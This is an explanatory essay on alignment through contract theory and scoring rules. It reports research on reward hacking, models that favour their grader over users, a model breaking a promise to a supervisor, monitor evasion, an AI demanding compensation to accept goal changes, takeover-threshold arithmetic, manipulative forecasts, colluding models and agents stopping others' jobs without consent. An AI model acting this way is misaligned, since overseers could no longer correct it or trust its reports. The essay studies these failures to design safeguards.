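An ideal contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people almost never write one. They cannot foresee every situation, courts cannot verify everything that matters, and drafting extra clauses costs time and money. Even a simple order for 100 pounds of peas at 200 dollars doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

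Rewards for AI systems have gaps for similar reasons. OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points. It learned to circle a group of targets that earned points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such gaps as routine and largely unavoidable, so they want designers to plan for them.

Human contracts have gaps, but they work because courts and social norms fill them. Suppose a homeowner pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase is in the way. The contract does not mention the vase, but the worker walks around it because breaking it could mean paying for the damage, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase.

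Penalizing a robot that carries boxes for breaking things would not be enough. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need, breaking a vase on the way doesn't matter, unless perhaps the vase is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing a community's values into a reward is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They would rather build AI systems that can work out what the community's norms require in each new case.

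Language models have made part of designing incentives for AI much easier since 2018, because they have learned a great deal about human norms from text. Getting a model to act on that knowledge is harder when the reward favours other behaviour. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proves that if a scorer checks only whether agents complete their task, selection favours agents that ignore everything else, whatever objectives they started with.

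### When a stronger reward does harm

Holmström and Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that when only part of the work is easy to measure, rewarding that part can draw effort away from the rest. Suppose an agent divides ten units of effort between two tasks, each worth twice the square root of the effort spent on it. If the principal rewards only the first task and the agent cares only about the reward, the agent spends all ten units on that task and produces a value of 2√10, or about 6.3. An even split would produce 2√5 + 2√5, or about 8.9.

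Many human agents also care about the work itself. Suppose this agent values both tasks equally on a flat wage, and a reward for the first task makes it count for more:

| Weight the agent gives the measured task | Effort on each task | Value of the measured task | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the other task (flat wage) | 5 and 5 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| Twice as much | 8 and 2 | 5.7 | 8.5 |
| Three times as much | 9 and 1 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
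| All of it | 10 and 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Each increase in the reward improves the measured result but lowers the total. A flat wage can be better even if the agent works less under it, since any even split of more than five units is worth more than ten units on the measured task alone. Holmström and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why a school might pay teachers a fixed salary instead of a bonus for test scores.

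Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the result to self-driving cars. A developer can easily reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but not for helping traffic flow by accommodating other drivers. The developer may therefore do better with a weaker reward for arriving quickly. The general problem, that a measure becomes less reliable once somebody uses it as a target, is known as Goodhart's law.

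In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to find bad behaviour in other models. They first rewarded this auditor for how concerning its results were, and then for identifying a behaviour they had planted. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

Rosu and Wang solved much of the problem with a better measure. They had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and mixed in harmless models to discourage false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. So before weakening a reward, a developer should check for another way to measure the neglected task.

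In the two-task example, the damage is limited because the agent can do no worse than give the second task zero effort. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens without such a floor. They prove that optimising an incomplete objective for long enough can push a person's welfare below any level, under these conditions:

- The person values several things and always prefers more of each.
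- The things compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.
- The AI's objective leaves out at least one of them.
- The AI can reduce what the objective leaves out to extremely low levels.
- Within the available resources, gains in some things cannot make up for ever larger losses in others.

For example, suppose two goods share ten units of resources, and welfare is the sum of their natural logarithms. The AI's objective includes only the first good:

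| Units for the good in the objective | Units for the omitted good | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.3 |
| 9.9999 | 0.0001 | −6.9 |

Welfare rises at first, so the objective would look fine in an early test. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better by updating the objective as the AI works. In the example, someone who noticed the shortage of the second good could change the objective halfway. The theorem concerns optimisation that continues indefinitely, so it has little bearing on a weak system or one that stops early. The result is more worrying for a system powerful enough to keep going after people object.

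### Leaving the decision to a person

If every objective is incomplete, people need to be able to stop the AI. However, an AI with a fixed objective has an incentive to prevent this, because it usually achieves less of the objective when it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) explores a possible solution, in which the AI's objective is to satisfy the human's preferences but it is uncertain what they are. The AI can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide.

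Suppose the action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the human never makes mistakes, deferring to the human is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it is bad. The AI therefore does best by deferring and leaving the off switch enabled.

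If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e. At an error rate of 10 percent, deferring is worth 5, and at 40 percent it is worth 2, the same as acting at once. Above 40 percent, the AI would serve the human better by acting without deferring.

When the possible gain and loss are equal, deferring is better than acting only if the human's error rate is below the AI's own chance of being wrong. An AI that is 99 percent sure its action is right would therefore defer only to someone who makes mistakes less than 1 percent of the time. This is reasonable if the AI's confidence is justified. But if training has made it very confident in a wrong idea of what people want, it will ignore the human when the off switch is needed most. Developers should try to make the AI appropriately uncertain and also keep the off switch out of its control.

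The human's error rate also depends on what the AI reveals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to do so in practice. A supervisor who sees only what the AI chooses to report may have formal authority without real authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a well-informed boss can make an agent less willing to investigate, because the boss may overrule whatever the agent proposes. A company may therefore gain by keeping its managers less informed. With a powerful AI this would be dangerous, because an uninformed person cannot use the off switch well.

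Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest that an AI's willingness to ask for help could reveal its aims. An AI that shares the human's aims loses little when the human overrules it, while a misaligned one loses more. Economists call this costly signalling. For example, a degree can signal ability to an employer if less able people find it much harder to earn one. But a misaligned AI could ask about many trivial decisions and stay quiet about the important ones, so developers would have to check what it asks about as well as how often it asks.

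### Models that learn to please their grader

In the off-switch game, the AI's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences. Real training may instead produce a model whose goal is to please its grader. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes two problems that people often confuse: reward-hacking, which is earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend, and reward-seeking, which is working out what would earn a high reward and then doing it.

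The boat in the racing game was reward-hacking, but it had no concept of a reward. A model that decides against faking a test result because a grader might notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves well. Meinke worries that such a model will misbehave once it expects graders to be absent or easy to fool.

As long as the grader rewards what people want, a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave identically. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart by changing what models believe about their graders. The researchers trained one copy of a model on invented articles and memos in which the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and a second copy on documents with those preferences swapped. If each copy uses the quotation marks it believes the grader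 prefers, the model is putting the grader ahead of its users.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. The results changed much less over training when the documents instead described a conflict between users and developers, so training had not simply made the model more obedient to everyone.

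They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not finish its task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

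The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often with no documents as with documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task. It became honest mainly when it learned that honesty would be rewarded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, Højmark and colleagues report a similar effect in a test where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports.

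The method gave sensible results on models whose tendencies were already known. The average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 in the original.

The o3 results come from a single training run without safety training, so they do not show how released models behave. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The outcome may depend on how much reinforcement learning a model gets and on which tasks. However, Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence from another developer, Anthropic, which found that about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs of grader awareness, even though neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning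 mentioned grading.

### Which behaviours spread

Researchers have begun to predict which behaviours training will make more common. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the pull of training towards a behaviour is roughly proportional to:

g × π × (1 − π)

Here g is the extra reward that the behaviour earns and π is the share of attempts that show it. For the same extra reward, training pushes about 25 times as strongly toward a behaviour that appears in half of all attempts as toward one that appears in 1 percent. A rare bad habit can therefore grow slowly for a long time and then spread quickly. The model's developers compared such predictions with results from 318 training runs and used them to design filters and reward changes against unwanted habits such as needless formatting. Deception would be harder to predict, because researchers would first have to measure how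 often it happens.

Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues present a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It measures the separate pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. A trick that works on one kind of task is reinforced only when that task comes up, whereas working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced on every task. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, with enough variety, reward-seeking comes to dominate even if it starts out very rare.

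When a model has learned the wrong lesson from a narrow set of tasks, developers often add more varied ones. This should help against a habit like circling for points, but if the prediction is right, it may strengthen a habit of studying the grader.

Better monitoring is another remedy, and Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses its limits. Suppose a model earns 10 points for finishing a task. It has a 40 percent chance of finishing if it obeys a safety rule and a 90 percent chance if it breaks the rule. A monitor catches 30 percent of violations and deducts 20 points for each. Obeying then earns 4 points on average, while breaking the rule earns 9 − 6, or 3. (The figures are invented.)

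If further training teaches the model to evade the monitor, so that the monitor catches only 10 percent of violations, breaking the rule earns 7 points. More training has made the model less safe, which is Baum's main worry. The developer could raise the penalty to 120 points, which would again remove the incentive to break the rule. But if the monitor also wrongly flags 5 percent of honest attempts, obeying the rule earns −2 points, and the model does best by refusing the task.

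Training a model in good behaviour separately from its ordinary tasks may not solve this either. Baum argues that a model that can tell the two apart can learn to follow the rules only during the behaviour training.

### Where the comparison with employees fails

Unlike an employer, who pays a worker who already has aims, a developer creates the agent's aims. The "reward" is a signal that changes the model, not something it receives and spends. Siegmann adds that a developer can reward an AI only in advance, during training. She compares this to a re-education camp, where prisoners may pretend to have changed, or may learn behaviour that fails them in the outside world.

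Partly because of these differences, Siegmann doubts that the comparison will help solve the problem, though she thinks the skills economists learn from studying contracts may still be useful. A developer might be able to train an agent that isn't self-interested, and would then not need the incentive payments that contract theory studies.

When a manager's work is hard to measure, a standard solution is for the owner to sell the firm to the manager, who then bears all the consequences of each decision. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest an equivalent for AI, in which the reward for a system that labels photographs on a social network also depends on the network's size, advertising revenue and bad publicity. This would give the system a reason to avoid offensive labels that nobody had thought to forbid. But the company's results leave out most harm to outsiders, so the AI, like the company,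 would have little incentive to avoid these externalities.

Siegmann wrote in 2023 that Goodhart's law had become much less of a concern for language models trained on human feedback, but would probably be a concern for models trained on outcomes. Developers have since greatly expanded outcome-based training. The o3 results also make it more useful to compare models with employees. A model that tracks what its grader rewards responds to incentives much like a worker who watches the boss, so contract theory should predict its behaviour fairly well, though the theory is a poor guide to a model that has simply acquired good habits.

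### Bargaining with AI systems

If an advanced AI ends up with aims of its own, people may have to negotiate with it. In human contracts, one side often has to pay the other to accept a change. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a developer may similarly have to compensate an AI that can resist changes to its goals. Suppose the AI expects 10 units of whatever it values if its goal stays the same, and 4 if the developer changes it. It would accept the change only if the developer gave it at least 6 units in compensation. The original reward therefore affects how much compensation later corrections require, and an AI that foresees the negotiation has a reason to make itself harder to correct.

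*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) makes the broader proposal that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. It argues that people and misaligned AI systems with human-level abilities would otherwise be in a prisoner's dilemma, with each side tempted to disable the other. Protecting AI systems from needless harm, as the law protects some animals, would do little to reduce that temptation. With the proposed rights, both sides could profit from trade, and they would lose those profits in a conflict.

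For example, suppose peace is worth 3 to each side. Attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and if both attack, each gets 1. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If trade adds 2 to the value of peace for each side, peace is worth 5 and a surprise attack only 4, so neither side wants to break the peace. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, because it gets 1 instead of 0. The rights therefore make peace possible but don't guarantee it.

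Trade protects people only while the AI expects more from it than from trying to take over. If trade is worth 20 to an AI, full control is worth 100, and a failed attempt leaves it with nothing, it would attempt a takeover once its chance of success passed 20 percent. An AI that trades peacefully while it is weak might therefore stop when it becomes stronger, and property rights could help it grow stronger by letting it buy chips and hire people. Comparative advantage means that even an AI that is better at everything gains more from trading with people than from not trading, but not that it gains more from trading than from seizing the land and energy they use.

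The rights would also have to bind both sides. An AI has little reason to trust a contract with a company that can delete or retrain it, so the law would have to restrict those powers, but developers need them to correct a dangerous system. An AI that breaks a contract is also difficult to punish, since a system with few assets cannot pay damages and one that can copy itself may be hard to identify.

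A developer could avoid some of these problems with a narrower deal, in which it offers to pay an AI for revealing that it is misaligned. If hiding gives the AI a 5 percent chance of gaining 100, hiding is worth 5, so an offer of 6 is enough if the AI is certain that the developer will pay. If the AI thinks there is only a 50 percent chance of payment, the offer has to be above 10. An independent trustee holding the money could make the promise more believable.

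Such an offer could also prompt false confessions, just as Rosu and Wang's first rewards led their auditor to invent alarming findings. The developer should therefore reward only evidence that people can check, such as the location of a flaw the AI had hidden in its own code.

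## Getting honest predictions from an AI system

People cannot check an AI's forecast until the event happens, which may be too late, whereas they can check a flaw that an AI reveals in its own code. They are likely to rely on AI forecasts anyway, because the forecasts have become very good. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. A year earlier, the British system ManticAI had come eighth (Booth, 2025, *British AI beats human experts in contest to predict future*).

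The best professional forecasters and the best AI systems now predict about equally well. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals beat every individual AI system.

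Contest results show how well AI systems forecast events they cannot influence. When a government acts on an AI's forecasts, it gives the AI influence over events, and an AI trained to score well may then gain by giving false forecasts.

### Why truth usually pays

A proper scoring rule is a payment for forecasts that is highest, on average, when the forecaster reports its true belief. One example is the quadratic rule. A forecaster who announces a probability p loses (1 − p)² points if the event happens and p² points if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the expected loss is:

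q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is the penalty for inaccuracy, which is zero when p equals q. If q is 25 percent, announcing 25 percent loses 0.19 points on average, while announcing either 0 or 50 percent loses 0.25.

The second term measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest when q is 50 percent and zero when the outcome is certain. The proof that honest forecasts minimize expected loss treats this term as fixed. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, which McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. If a forecast can change q, the forecaster can also reduce its loss by making the event more predictable.

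### Forecasts that change the event

Suppose an AI publishes the probability p that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. A higher number frightens more of them, so the actual probability of a bank run is 0.1 + 0.6p. (The figures are invented.)

| Announced probability | Actual probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.25 |
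| 100% | 70% | 0.30 |

Only the 25 percent forecast is self-consistent, meaning it is still correct after people have read it. But the AI scores best by falsely announcing that a run is impossible.

This lie helps the bank only by luck. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a bank for which forecasts of a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a run would each be accurate once announced. Under the quadratic rule, the AI scores best by announcing that a run is certain, and a run then happens about 95 percent of the time. The AI could have accurately announced 10 percent, which would have been far better for the customers.

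Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the truth scores best) can fail in this way. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly self-consistent. They also limit how wrong it can be. For a yes-or-no event under the quadratic rule:

error ≤ influence × distance of the announcement from 50 percent

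Influence is the most that the actual probability can change when the announced probability changes by one percentage point. In the first bank example, influence is 0.6, so the error can be at most 30 percentage points. The actual error is 10. An AI with little influence can therefore gain only from small errors.

Other scoring rules can make the error on a yes-or-no event as small as the designer likes. In the first example, a rule that limits the error to one percentage point would lead the AI to announce 27.5 percent, and the probability of a run would then be 26.5 percent. But such rules make the stakes extremely uneven. This one penalizes a small error about 22,000 times as heavily when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. An AI trained this way might forecast badly wherever the stakes were low. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any rule with such a limit,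 the stakes grow exponentially more uneven as the permitted error shrinks.

With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 cases with five outcomes under the quadratic rule. The average error was about as large as overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by 7.

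### Training without a reason to steer

Developers can avoid much of the problem by training the AI on past outcomes and treating those outcomes as fixed. Suppose the AI in the first example starts by announcing 0. Runs happen 10 percent of the time, so it learns to announce 10 percent. That announcement raises the actual rate to 16 percent, announcing 16 percent raises it to 19.6, and the forecasts eventually settle at 25. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods of this kind lead to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions. If there are several such forecasts, the starting point affects which one the AI reaches, so the AI is not choosing the one with the best score.

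Steering could still develop in other ways. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a developer may train many models and keep those with the best scores, which favours models that make events predictable. A model could also learn to search for high-scoring answers, much as some models learn to work out what their grader rewards.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a simple test for whether a model uses its predictions to steer events. Researchers tell the model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask it which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. A bias towards simple experiments would suggest that the model is steering towards futures that are easy to predict.

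Another approach is to hide some forecasts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a "counterfactual oracle", an AI that predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. The system occasionally withholds an answer from its users, and the developer can score the AI only on those answers. If the chance of a bank run without any forecast is 20 percent, the AI scores best by predicting 20 percent. This method suits warnings, since a regulator wants to know what will happen if it does nothing. It is less suited to predicting what happens once a forecast is published. In the example, publishing the 20 percent figure raises the actual probability to 22 percent, and the gap could be much larger if people react strongly.

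*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes the forecaster's incentive to manipulate events.

### Forecasts that decide what people do

A government choosing between two safety policies can ask the AI for a conditional forecast for each. The forecast then does not affect the outcome once the policy is fixed, but the AI can still influence which policy people choose.

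Suppose plan A has a 50 percent chance of success and plan B has 25 percent. A government asks an AI to forecast each plan's chance of success, carries out the plan with the higher forecast and scores that forecast with the quadratic rule. If the AI is honest, the government chooses A, and the AI's expected loss is 0.25. If the AI claims that A has only a 20 percent chance, the government chooses B, and the expected loss falls to 0.19 because B's result is easier to predict. The government doesn't discover the lie because it never tries plan A.

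Othman and Sandholm (2010) used a similar example in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*. They proved that if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a single forecaster's advice leads to the best action.

Decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each possible action and the organiser cancels all bets on the actions not taken, have the same weakness. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance, but the last trader knows that the figure for solar should be one third. If the trader corrects only that figure, the company chooses wind and the trader earns nothing. If the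 trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and pays the trader for the correction.

Chen and colleagues show how choosing the action at random can restore honesty. Every action must have some chance of being chosen, and the organiser divides the score for the chosen action by its chance. If the government carries out the worse-looking plan 1 percent of the time, the organiser multiplies the score for that plan by 100. The AI's expected loss is then the sum of its losses on both plans, whichever one it makes look better. It expects to lose 0.44 points if it is honest and 0.53 if it lies about plan A.

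The drawback is that the government must sometimes do what it believes is wrong. Suppose one option is to release an AI model that has a 10 percent chance of doing 2 trillion dollars of harm. Choosing it once in 100 decisions would cost 2 billion dollars per decision on average. Choosing it once in a million would cost only 200,000 dollars, but the AI might then finish its training without that forecast ever being tested. The AI also has to believe that the government would go through with a terrible choice.

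The decision-maker could instead ask the AI only for a recommendation and reward it according to the result. A company that cares only about profit could pay the AI a share of the profit, which would give it a reason to recommend the most profitable action without the company having to make any choices at random. For decisions about safety, somebody would have to put a value on every outcome, which brings back the problem of incomplete rewards. The decision-maker would also lose the forecasts, which could help in judging the advice.

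Conditional forecasts may also be inaccurate even when they are honest. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test whether AI systems can predict the effects of a decision. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times, which is impossible with a real policy.

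### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more AI systems for predictions and score each one by its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A system then gains nothing by persuading the government to choose a plan that is easier to predict, because the other systems benefit equally.

In one version, the government uses the most favourable forecast it receives for each plan. The table applies this to plans A and B, with both systems honest about B:

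| Forecasts for plan A (truth: 50 percent) | Plan chosen | Score of system 1 | Score of system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 50 percent | A | 0 | 0 |
| System 1 says 20 percent, system 2 says 50 | A | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Both say 20 percent | B | 0 | 0 |

If both systems lie, either can gain 0.09 points by switching to the truth, so the shared lie is unstable. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the government chooses the best plan and gets honest forecasts about it. Forecasts about rejected plans can still be somewhat wrong. The government can get honest forecasts for more of them by choosing at random only among plans it finds acceptable, so it never has to risk a catastrophe. It can also find the best of 1,000 plans in about ten rounds by repeatedly comparing one half of the list with the other.

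Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded the networks for influencing the decision-maker's choice of action. Without competition, the networks' accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both kept improving. Competition between two different predictions from the same network also removed manipulation that the network had already learned, faster than training that only stopped rewarding manipulation.

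This evidence is encouraging but small-scale. Hudson's proofs assume that all the systems have the same information and aim only for high scores. Two copies of a misaligned model might share a goal that outweighs their scores, and give the same false prediction to achieve it. Using models from different developers would make this less likely.

### Scoring answers without knowing the truth

All these scoring rules need an outcome to compare with the forecast. For some questions, such as whether a complicated safety argument contains a mistake, the truth may never become clear. Peer prediction instead scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other respondents' answers.

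Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this to language models. Several models answer a question, and another model, called the expert, estimates how likely each answer is. The expert then sees one model's answer and revises its estimate of another's. The first model's score is:

log(probability of the other answer after seeing the first) − log(probability before)

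For example, suppose two honest models agree on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions, and "yes" and "no" are equally common. Before seeing one model's answer, the expert gives each possible answer from the other a 50 percent chance. After seeing it, the expert gives the matching answer an 80 percent chance. An honest model scores log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, when the other model agrees and log(0.2/0.5), or −0.92, when it disagrees, for an average of 0.19. A model that always gives the opposite of its real answer averages −0.64. A model that answers at random scores zero if the expert knows to ignore it.

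Qiu and colleagues tested the method on about 37,000 questions from 85 fields. They first trained a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model helping to train it had only 135 million parameters, under 2 percent as many. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well.

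Peer prediction was also better at detecting deception by much larger models. Direct judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap widened, and it still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold. A typical peer prediction run takes 20 to 80 hours of chip time, compared with 10 to 30 for a direct judge.

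These models lied because the researchers had instructed or trained them to, and the questions had known answers. A model that lies rarely, and only about important matters, would be harder to catch. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium when everyone starts from the same beliefs, and an approximate equilibrium when starting beliefs differ but the group is large and varied enough. But they note that their theorems do not cover collusion. Suppose two models base their answers on a feature of each question that the expert cannot detect, and the expert learns only that they always agree. Each model then scores log(1/0.5), or 0.69, far more than the 0.19 it would score by answering honestly.

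Peer prediction also rewards models for reporting their beliefs, even when those beliefs are wrong. If all the models learned the same mistake from similar training data, they score well by honestly repeating it. Developers could check for both problems by mixing in questions whose answers they know, as long as the models cannot identify those questions.

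## Managing many AI agents that serve many people

Contracts and scoring rules deal with one AI system, or with a few that answer the same question. People are also starting to use large groups of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Some groups work as a team for one employer, while in others each agent represents a different person. Even if every agent behaves well by itself, the group can produce a bad result.

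### Faults that nobody checks for

Suppose any agent in a team can check a program for a dangerous fault. If at least one does, every agent gains 5 units, but each agent that checks loses 1 unit. Economists call this a volunteer's dilemma, because each agent gains more when another agent does the checking.

An agent that doesn't check loses the 5 units only if nobody else checks. If the agents cannot coordinate and all use the same strategy, they settle where that has a probability of 1/5, which makes checking and not checking equally good. With n agents, the chance that nobody at all checks is then (1/5)^(n/(n − 1)):

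| Agents | Chance that a given agent checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

Reducing the cost of a check to 0.1 units would cut the chance that a team of ten misses the fault to 1.3 percent. In the model, making one agent responsible for checking solves the problem completely, because that agent can no longer count on the others to do it.

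Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested real teams in which a manager agent and eight programmer agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. Catching that many would have cost an average of at least $1,445, so the agents had to decide which target to miss.

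Across five Claude models, programs written by a single agent caught about 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than programs written by a team. The gap was 59 points for the most capable model, Mythos Preview, and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. But when the agents built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore cannot use tests of a single agent, or one test of a team, to predict how safe a team will be.

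In the sepsis task, teams tested the finished program less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix it when they did. These differences statistically account for 84 percent of the gap, though they explain much less of it in the news task. The table shows how changes to the team affected the sepsis results:

| Change | Extra sepsis cases caught, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 (possibly chance) |
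| Written safety specification | 15 |
| One agent in charge of safety | 26 |
| Specification and safety lead together | 32 |

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The volunteer's dilemma could explain why the safety lead succeeded, but the cause is probably different. These agents shared a goal and had nothing to gain individually by leaving the checking to others. They mostly kept to their assigned work, as their training encourages. Clear authority to fix other agents' work may therefore help more than a reward for checking it.

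### Separate agents and shared resources

Agents that represent different people may also compete for the same resource. Suppose two researchers share 100 units of computing. One has a job that needs 80 units and is worth 10, and the other has a job that needs 60 units and is worth 4. An unfinished job is worth nothing. If each researcher's agent starts its own job, each job gets 50 units and neither finishes. A single agent working for both researchers would run only the first job.

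Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared these two arrangements in simulated workplaces. In one, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers needed to get their changes into a shared project before a deadline. In the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The separate agents could send each other messages:

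| Setting and measure | Model | Separate agents | One shared agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of the best possible value | Opus 5 | 30% | 64% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 12% | 32% |
| Shared software project, share of the best possible value | Opus 5 | 81% | 92% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic, share of urgent patients booked in time without another patient losing out | Opus 5 | 71% | 84% |
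| | Sonnet 5 | 65% | 74% |

With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents instead interfered with other users, stopping or shrinking their jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so judging runs by total value alone would reward it.

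In a fourth setting, agents placed group orders and bookings. When one user made a special request, another user's agent often completed the order before reading the message about it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73 percent of these cases succeeded under the rule, compared with 46 percent when rerun without it.

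Better instructions also worked, raising the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents in the clinic to 95 percent, above the shared agent's original score. Separate agents can therefore do well, but each setting needed a different remedy, and agents serving people who don't know each other may have nobody to give them all the same instructions.

Everyone using a shared agent outside the laboratory would have to trust whoever runs it. If the agent ranks jobs by importance, users also have a reason to exaggerate how important theirs are. Charging for computing time would discourage that, but it would favour users with more money.

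Another difficulty is that copies of the same model tend to make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. Groups using the Sol model completed 6.0 jobs on average, compared with 7.25 when each agent received a different number and 5.1 when all nine received the same number. Different numbers give identical agents a way to make different choices, much as some cities let cars with odd and even number plates drive on different days. This did not work for Haiku agents, which all made the same choice whatever number they received.

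### Agents that keep prices high

Sometimes the public is better off if agents fail to cooperate. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two language models set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each model saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation, and the models could not communicate except through prices. Each unit cost 1 to make. The experiment's demand formula gives these profits per round:

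| Prices | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 22.3 |
| Both charge the monopoly price, 1.92 | 33.8 |
| One charges 1.92, the other undercuts it at 1.66 | 20.1 and 41.1 |

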